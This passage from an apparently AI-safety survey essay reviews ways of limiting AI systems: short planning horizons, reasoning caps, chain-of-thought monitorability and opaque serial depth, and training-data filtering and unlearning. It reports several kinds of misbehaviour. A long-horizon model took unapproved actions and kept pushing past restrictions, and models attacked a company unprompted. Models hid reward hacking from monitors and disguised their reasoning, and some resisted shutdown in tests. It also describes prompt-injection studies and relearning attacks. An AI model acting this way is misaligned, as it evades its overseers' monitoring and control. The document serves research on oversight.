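Substituting this into MONA's objective gives the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent still considers only one step at a time, but each step's reward now includes everything that followed. If a manager rated each of the purchasing system's emails by year-end profits, a lie that secured a cheap contract would get a high rating.

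Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between pure prediction and this extreme. The safest overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In the main experiments, the overseer judged how useful an action seemed, assuming the agent would continue. A prediction market could give better forecasts, but the traders might notice that an agent was about to cheat successfully and therefore forecast a high reward.

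The researchers tested one of the riskier options on the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions.

Some popular training methods look like MONA but have this problem. Ma and colleagues check how much of the task is complete after every action, and reward any progress. *Tev* (2026), from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a similar reward in 1,170 training environments. The resulting model matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam when each model had five attempts. This is good evidence that step-by-step rewards help with long tasks. However, these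 rewards measure what an action achieved, and Ma and colleagues also let later rewards count towards earlier actions.

An overseer that ignores results can't reward a good idea it doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They accept this loss for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but don't recommend MONA for today's weaker systems. In the comments on their blog post, one of them suggests relaxing the method slightly by letting the overseer see the immediate effect of an action. A person training an agent to book a restaurant could then see that it had opened the menu by mistake.

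### Long tasks in practice

Meanwhile, companies are training models to work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model took unapproved actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

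OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, let users see more clearly what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious cases.

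The incidents show that testing a model on short tasks can miss problems that appear on long ones. OpenAI also warns that every step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not, and a MONA overseer would face the same difficulty. The incidents don't show that the model had long-term goals of its own. In one of them, it published a result it was supposed to share only inside the company, because the public instructions for the task told participants to publish. This looks more like excessive determination to finish a job than a plan to gain power.

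Persistence may be hard to separate from usefulness. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model before and after training on whole tasks. In identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game. But when the researchers inserted a mistake first, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one.

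So training on whole tasks mostly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going. A model trained with a short horizon could lose some of that ability, which is much of what customers want from a system that works alone for days. It might also be more likely to stop when it reaches a restriction, but nobody has yet tested this on a model like OpenAI's.

### Shah's argument from training length

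Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, thinks the tasks in ordinary training may already be short enough to make the worst outcomes unlikely. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself, he accepted that developers might easily train AI systems to be deceptive by accident. But he expects the tasks they use for reinforcement learning to last "a week or a month at most", not a year.

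He argues that we should expect a system to learn to seek whatever gives it a high score by the end of that period. Taking over the world would serve a goal that extends much further into the future. He replies in the same way to people who point to models that already cheat in training, since cheating for a score this week is different from pursuing an ambitious long-term plan.

The difference between a one-week and a one-month horizon could matter a great deal. In the earlier example of an agent that could seize its own reward process, a takeover benefits the agent only if its horizon is more than nine times as long as the preparation. The agent would have just over three days to prepare with a one-month horizon, and less than 19 hours with a one-week horizon. A faster or more capable system would need less time to prepare, so the same horizon would give less protection as systems improved.

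Shah also assumes that a system's goals extend about as far ahead as its training did. He concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think people should expect it by default. The results on task length give some reason for caution, because models do carry skills from short training to longer work. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether they carry over goals in the same way. The company reports that its model can work for days or weeks, but not how long its training tasks were.

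If Shah is right, developers may not be about to build the long-term planning agents that the proposal would forbid. But if longer training keeps making models more useful, the maximum may rise above a month.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody has yet shown whether training with a short horizon can compete with ordinary training on realistic long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks on which ordinary training was likely to go wrong. That was sensible for testing safety, but developers can learn little from it about how much performance they would usually lose. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked for a comparison on tasks that nobody had selected for being easy to cheat on. The researchers replied that they wanted one too. They had tried more realistic settings, but had struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work on language models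 over many steps. They expected this to be easier by the time of their reply, but most of the team had moved on.

A convincing experiment would train several copies of the same language model on tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, such as office work, programming and running a simulated business. One copy would receive ordinary training without discounting. Another would be trained with MONA, with an overseer that never sees the final results. Others would have horizons of perhaps 5 and 20 steps. Every copy would get the same computing power, and the same feedback wherever the methods allow it. The researchers would repeat this with models of several sizes, because Ma and colleagues' comparison suggests that a short horizon may reduce the performance of larger models more.

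They would then score every copy on new tasks, including some much longer than any in training, using checks the models could not influence. The most useful measure would be the share of ordinary training's improvement that MONA keeps. In Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the largest model completed 37.3% of tasks before training and 75.0% after ordinary training on final results. If MONA brought it to 70%, it would keep about 87% of the improvement, and many companies might accept that loss for a safer system. If it kept 87% on tasks with 20 steps but only 30% on tasks with 200, competition would push developers back towards long horizons.

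Researchers could also use the same models to test Shah's prediction. They could train some of these models on tasks lasting a simulated week, then offer each one an option that slightly reduces its reward now but increases it on day 40, without telling it to care about the later date. A model that consistently gave up reward within the week for the later reward would have goals that extend beyond the period it was trained on.

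## Limiting how much a system reasons, and how much of it is hidden

A system with a short planning horizon can still reason at length about each decision. Developers can cap the amount of reasoning, for example by letting the purchasing system write no more than 1,000 words per order. Or they can allow as much reasoning as the system needs, but require any long stretch of it to pass through text that a person could read. These limits can conflict, because a word cap gives the manager less to read, and a system trained under it may learn to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

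### When more thinking makes things worse

Models usually become more accurate when they reason longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for exceptions. In one set-up, they told each model how much to reason, from nothing to about 16,000 tokens. In the other, they let the model decide, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

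In one task, models read that "you have an apple and an orange", along with as many as five irrelevant statements about probability, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time after reasoning at length. With all five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and it improved with more reasoning when the distractions were pieces of computer code and the researchers set the length of the reasoning.

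In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Showing the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this without limiting its reasoning.

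The logic puzzle results show why a cap on reasoning might not help. Longer answers were less accurate when the researchers left the length open, but the results were mixed when they set it. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, and cutting it off would not fix that. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety tests. In one, called Survival Instinct, a typical question is whether the model is okay with its developers' plan to unplug it. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

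Sonnet 4's result is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes a model dangerous, because the test measures what a model says about being switched off, not whether it would act to prevent it. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being switched off when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it described a "subtle reluctance" and often questioned whether that was real or simulated. The denials may be stock answers learned in training, in which case a cap on reasoning would hide the reluctance without removing it.

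### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is just unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split the error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

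Suppose that three purchasing systems each calculate four times when to reorder a part, and the right answer is a stock of 520.

| System | Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560, 560, 560, 560 | 560 | 1,600 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 480, 560, 480, 560 | 520 | 0 | 1,600 | 100% |
| C | 500, 580, 500, 580 | 540 | 400 | 1,600 | 80% |

System A always orders too early, as it might if it secretly favoured the supplier. System B errs in no consistent direction, so averaging its answers would remove the error. System C shows some of each kind of error. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

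The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questions. Inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. This does not seem to be only because harder questions take more reasoning, since the pattern also held among answers to the same question. When the researchers divided those answers into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

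A cap on reasoning would not necessarily make models more consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning seems to be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly, as in the logic puzzles.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

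Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would make a planned takeover somewhat less worrying, but not accidents such as CrowdStrike's faulty update. However, they believe their tasks rewarded roughly what the designers wanted, and they worry that if the training objective is flawed, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. The models that deceived suppliers while running simulated businesses may be closer to that case, since they were told only to make as much money as possible.

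### Resisting attacks

An attacker may benefit when a model reasons too little or too much. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut off a model's reasoning and made it answer when it reached its limit, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it stopped early.

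They tried three kinds of attack: an unrelated instruction hidden in a document, a request designed to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and a plainly harmful request. The table gives typical results.

| Attack | What the researchers checked | Model | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Final answer | QwQ-32B | About 35% | About 75% |
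| Extracting a secret | Final answer | QwQ-32B | About 60% | About 80% |
| Harmful request | Final answer | Qwen3-8B | About 70% | About 70% |
| Hidden instruction | Reasoning text | R1-Qwen-14B | About 90% | Below 20% |

The gains in the first two rows came about mainly because the researchers had told the models to ignore other instructions or protect the secret, and longer reasoning helped the models do so. Harmful requests are often ambiguous, which may be why thinking longer about them didn't help.

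The result reverses in the last row because that row counts anything unsafe in the reasoning, even if the final answer is fine. Every extra token is another chance to write something unsafe. If each token has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password succeeds as soon as it appears in reasoning they can see, but one who wants the system to send money succeeds only if the system acts. Developers can hide the reasoning from the public and still read it themselves. This protection is incomplete because some models use tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes trick a model into repeating its reasoning.

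Less thinking therefore reduces distraction by irrelevant material and leaks from visible reasoning, but it makes systems more vulnerable to hidden instructions. It makes little difference to how they handle harmful requests. None of these three studies tested whether a cap on reasoning would stop a system from carrying out a long plan to gain power. A low enough cap probably would, but it would also prevent much of the planning that customers want.

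A cap on reasoning also makes oversight harder. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that models are easier to supervise when they reason for longer. The researchers scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad behaviour they catch by the share of good behaviour they clear. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

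### Why long reasoning has to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for readable reasoning, which rests on how language models work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations wrote the position paper.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the layers and across to later tokens. Results from the top layers can return to the bottom only if the model writes them as a token and reads it back in. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the layers must therefore go through the text. Models learn to write by imitating people, so people can normally understand what they write.

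Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to reason in writing from a mere tendency to do so. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on tasks that may not have required any written reasoning. A monitor can use such remarks as long as models make them, but a model could stop making them and still be able to cheat.

Monitoring gives stronger protection when a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task, but only against harm that takes a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this probably includes sabotage and a model secretly copying itself to another computer. They warn that developers could lose this protection by adopting designs that reason internally. They ask developers to measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results and use them in decisions, such as whether to go back to an earlier version of a model if training has made its reasoning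 harder to follow.

### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. To find it, they break the model into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They then mark the readable points, usually the tokens, and count the operations along the longest path between them.

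Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. In one of their examples, a tiny network with two layers of four units has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first layer takes two steps, to multiply and apply a simple function. The second takes four because it also has to add four numbers, and the output takes three, to multiply and then add four numbers.

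Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. The size limit rules out a gigantic table of every possible question and answer, which would otherwise count as a very shallow circuit. Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, so they calculate an upper bound on the depth from a circuit they know.

Suppose the purchasing system is a small transformer that takes 100 steps to pass through its layers once and needs 50 passes to work out a delivery schedule. If it writes a token after each pass, the manager has 50 tokens to read, and no hidden stretch is longer than 100 steps. If it feeds its internal state back to itself instead, the manager sees nothing until the schedule appears, and the hidden stretch is 50 × 100 = 5,000 steps. Both versions take the same number of serial steps, so a limit on opaque serial depth would rule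 out the second without reducing the total reasoning.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, which are standard transformers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's.

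The number depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, passing on lists of numbers as well as tokens between revisions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable, 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states are readable, DiffusionGemma's bound is only 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's.

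The researchers then tested which was closer to the truth. They restricted the lists of numbers to information about the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before. With a slightly different restriction, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text or something close to it. Existing monitoring tests worked about equally well on both models. So a model can be far less opaque than its design suggests, although Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make its internal states much harder to read.

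### Judging a design before training

A limit would be more useful if developers could apply it before spending money on training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a version for this purpose, and published an earlier account of it in September on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They replace the question of whether a step is readable with rules about its origin. A step counts as readable if:

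- the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand;
- its possible outputs still come from that original vocabulary;
- nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal state.

An inspector can check these rules from the planned design, training method and way of running the model. For a standard transformer with L layers, an internal state of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

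L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the text passes through the whole stack three times before the model writes a token, the depth is 15,480. If the model feeds its state back for 1,000 reasoning steps, the depth is over 5 million.

By this count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly for years. A legal limit could therefore be set well above the depth of ordinary models and still forbid designs that do most of their reasoning internally. Sheffield and colleagues ask only that companies track and report the number. Companies that keep their designs secret could report their depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's.

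The rules have two drawbacks. If a model's written reasoning turns into gibberish during training, its measured depth does not change, because the tokens still come from the original vocabulary. The measure also makes the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro look more worrying than Sheffield and colleagues think it is, because a small part of its computation runs through many quick steps.

### The dispute over Astra

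In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source told The Information that Astra used "recurrent depth", according to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). In this design, also called a looped transformer, the model runs information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything.

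Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the 2025 position paper and Sheffield and colleagues' paper, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to find out what had happened.

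OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote the position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to design.

His figure is good evidence that Astra does not do most of its reasoning internally, since doing so would multiply its depth by hundreds or thousands. But the direction of change is less reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. With the usual design, even doubling the depth would take years of growth. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design either, so outsiders can't quantify the comparison.

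Many of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Several told Kahn they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow how models reasoned. One developer can't maintain this kind of restriction alone, which is a familiar problem.

Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour in the usual tests than those of earlier models. The tests don't show whether the looping caused this.

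Later research partly supported both Greenblatt and Pachocki. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some design changes help models reason without writing, and so does better text prediction. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) found the same link with text prediction, so the industry limits on perplexity that Pachocki has proposed might also slow the growth of hidden reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

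### What the limit might cost

Text carries far less information than a model's internal state. One of the networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits. Its internal state has 2,048 numbers, or about 33,000 bits if each number takes 16. A model that has to write down its intermediate results can't feed most of that state directly into its next step, though it can still look back at some of its earlier internal results.

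Companies also have a financial reason to build looped models, which use the same layers repeatedly. Looping lets a smaller, cheaper model do more computation before it writes each token. Many business customers are complaining about the price of the best models, and a company that accepts a strict limit on depth may have to charge more for the same performance.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much performance the best models would lose under such a limit, but two facts suggest that the loss has been small so far. Open-weight models have improved greatly while their depth has hardly grown, because developers had them write more. DiffusionGemma also lost no performance when researchers narrowed its internal channel to a few likely tokens. But it was not specifically trained to make heavy use of that channel, so a model built around internal reasoning might lose far more.

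### Readable reasoning can still mislead

A limit on depth guarantees that some of the reasoning behind a long calculation appears in the text, but not that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. The purchasing system might have to write out its delivery schedule but could decide to lie to a supplier without writing down any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens inside the model.

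Training can widen this gap. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's chain of thought. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Sheffield and colleagues' rules allow ordinary training on the chain of thought, so the pressure would not have changed the model's depth under those rules.

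A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to reshape their chains of thought when told to. But according to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, and nobody noticed when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist. OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen this ability.

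*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit information the monitor needs, it may present that information in a form nobody understands, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. A limit on depth helps mainly with the first problem, and only for long calculations. The paper reports that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, including models that had already become harder to follow. It doesn't establish how well the improvement lasts through further training or holds up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

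## Limiting what a system knows about the world

Limiting what a system knows about one subject, such as virology or hacking, leaves it able to plan and reason about other subjects, whereas a cap on reasoning affects all of them. The two main ways to limit knowledge are filtering the training data and unlearning.

### How filtering and unlearning work

Filtering happens before the model learns anything:

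1. Developers collect examples of text on the unwanted subject and of harmless text on neighbouring ones.
2. They use the examples to build a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to belong to the unwanted subject.
3. They run the classifier over the training data and delete everything that scores above a threshold.
4. They train the model from scratch on what remains.
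5. They test what the model knows. If it still knows too much, they have to change the filter and train again.

Unlearning starts from a finished model:

1. Developers collect a forget set of text on the unwanted subject and a retain set of other text.
2. They run both sets through the model and look at its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
3. They train the model further, so that its activity on the forget set becomes meaningless while its activity on the retain set stays the same.

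A well-known unlearning method called RMU does this by making the following sum as small as possible:

‖h(x_f) − u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h₀ is the model's original activity, h is its new activity, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The first term pushes the activity on forget-set text towards u, a random list of numbers. The second term penalises changes to the activity on retain-set text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

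Unlearning is far cheaper than filtering the training data, because it doesn't require training a new model. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that it can also often work from a sample of the unwanted material, whereas a filter has to find nearly all of it.

### Leaving out weapons-related biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To measure the models' knowledge safely, they used public multiple-choice questions that experts had written to be harmless but closely related to the dangerous material, such as questions about viruses that carry genes into cells.

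Their two-stage filter first checked each training document for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and were kept. A small classifier then selected which of the others to delete, using less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document flagged in the first stage, which removed 8–9% of the data.

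Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than an unfiltered model but better than models that had been through unlearning. They showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology.

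O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This training took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. The models were still resistant to relearning the material at the end, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. They think finding good training text would be harder. The documents and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons material would be harder to assemble. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore probably does more to stop an amateur than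 a government laboratory, which may already have such material.

Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and put a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer before each one. The filtered models answered these questions well. Models trained with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, did not, because the method disrupts the model's processing whenever the subject comes up. But every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with the summaries.

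Someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the scores overstate how much this helps an attacker. The result matters more for loss of control, because a system with internet access and a reason to find the missing facts can look them up and use them despite the filter.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Many documents mix subjects. An article about growing lettuce in water may include a sentence on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the article or leave the sentence in. A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted French phrases.

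Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it without damaging knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. One version kept the marked tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank placeholder and worked better.

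The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions after filtering. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology and about as well on other sciences. When Rathi and Radford asked them common health questions, the models usually gave wrong answers and sometimes absurd ones, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss as a slowdown in learning, which was more than 7,000-fold for the largest model. Suppose that training this model takes 7,000 hours on one chip. It would then predict medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data for one hour. Filtering whole documents slowed learning only about 30-fold, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have trained for about 233 hours.

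The ratio rose with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter the training data of much larger models. But the exact figure is uncertain. Training compute in a series like this grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained.

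The ratio also doesn't measure how much more computing power an attacker would need to restore the medical knowledge, because the attacker starts with a model that already knows English, chemistry and biology. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one that had been through RMU, an unlearning method. The model that could read the medical tokens needed three times as much, and the one trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much. With every method, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, though unlearning weakened fastest. So filtering removes more of the subject from larger models, but an attacker can restore it with a smaller fraction of the original training.

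Some researchers worry that a model that lacks knowledge of a harmful subject is harder to control, because it cannot recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is harmful.

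### Why unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place

A language model's knowledge of viruses overlaps with its knowledge of cells, laboratory methods and how scientists write, and is not stored in one place where someone could delete it. Unlearning has to make the model's answers on one subject worse while changing as little as possible elsewhere, and a small change is often enough to make those answers worse. The knowledge remains in the model, but the model no longer uses it properly.

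The speed of relearning is good evidence that unlearning does not fully remove knowledge from a model. Immediately after unlearning, Rathi and Radford's RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. When retrained, it improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

*Deep Ignorance* provides even clearer evidence that circuit breaking can leave knowledge in a model. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on general Wikipedia text, the ones that had been through circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of weapons-related biology, but the filtered models did not. Both were trained on the same text, which was not about weapons, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the circuit-broken models all along. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, just by adapting a model to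 its own documents.

Unlearning is still useful where attackers cannot retrain the model, as when a company keeps the parameters on its own computers. It also offsets some weaknesses of filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models with both safeguards resisted attacks better than models with either one, though they still failed when attackers both retrained them and supplied them with documents.

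### What gets past a filter

The best classifier that Rathi and Radford built still made mistakes, scoring 0.894 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many medical tokens it found with how often the tokens it marked were medical. Even a small increase in random errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by lowering the threshold for deletion, but this weakens the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a leading company would not have such models to use.

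Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem of dual-use knowledge such as virology, but developers can address it by controlling who has access to that knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A developer could produce the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a separate library that the model consults only for trusted users. This would work because filtered models make good use of documents people give them. Neither arrangement helps with an open-weight model, which anyone can connect to a library of their own.

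A model that reasons well might also work out what the filter removed. Suppose the purchasing company deletes every mention of when its auditors visit. The system still handles the hotel bookings, and it could infer the timing from the four rooms the company reserves for an accounting firm each March. The filter would leave these bookings in because none of them is sensitive on its own.

Rathi and Radford accept that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, which would make filtering less effective again at some larger model size. They add that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give monitors more to detect. This offers some protection, but only while that reasoning remains readable.

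Neither study properly tests the objection that a model could derive the filtered facts. Rathi and Radford's models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak reasoners by current standards. The results are good evidence that filtering works on a model that relies mostly on recall, but much weaker evidence that it works on one that can derive the missing facts.

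### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A much larger test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming material. Moonshot said it did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

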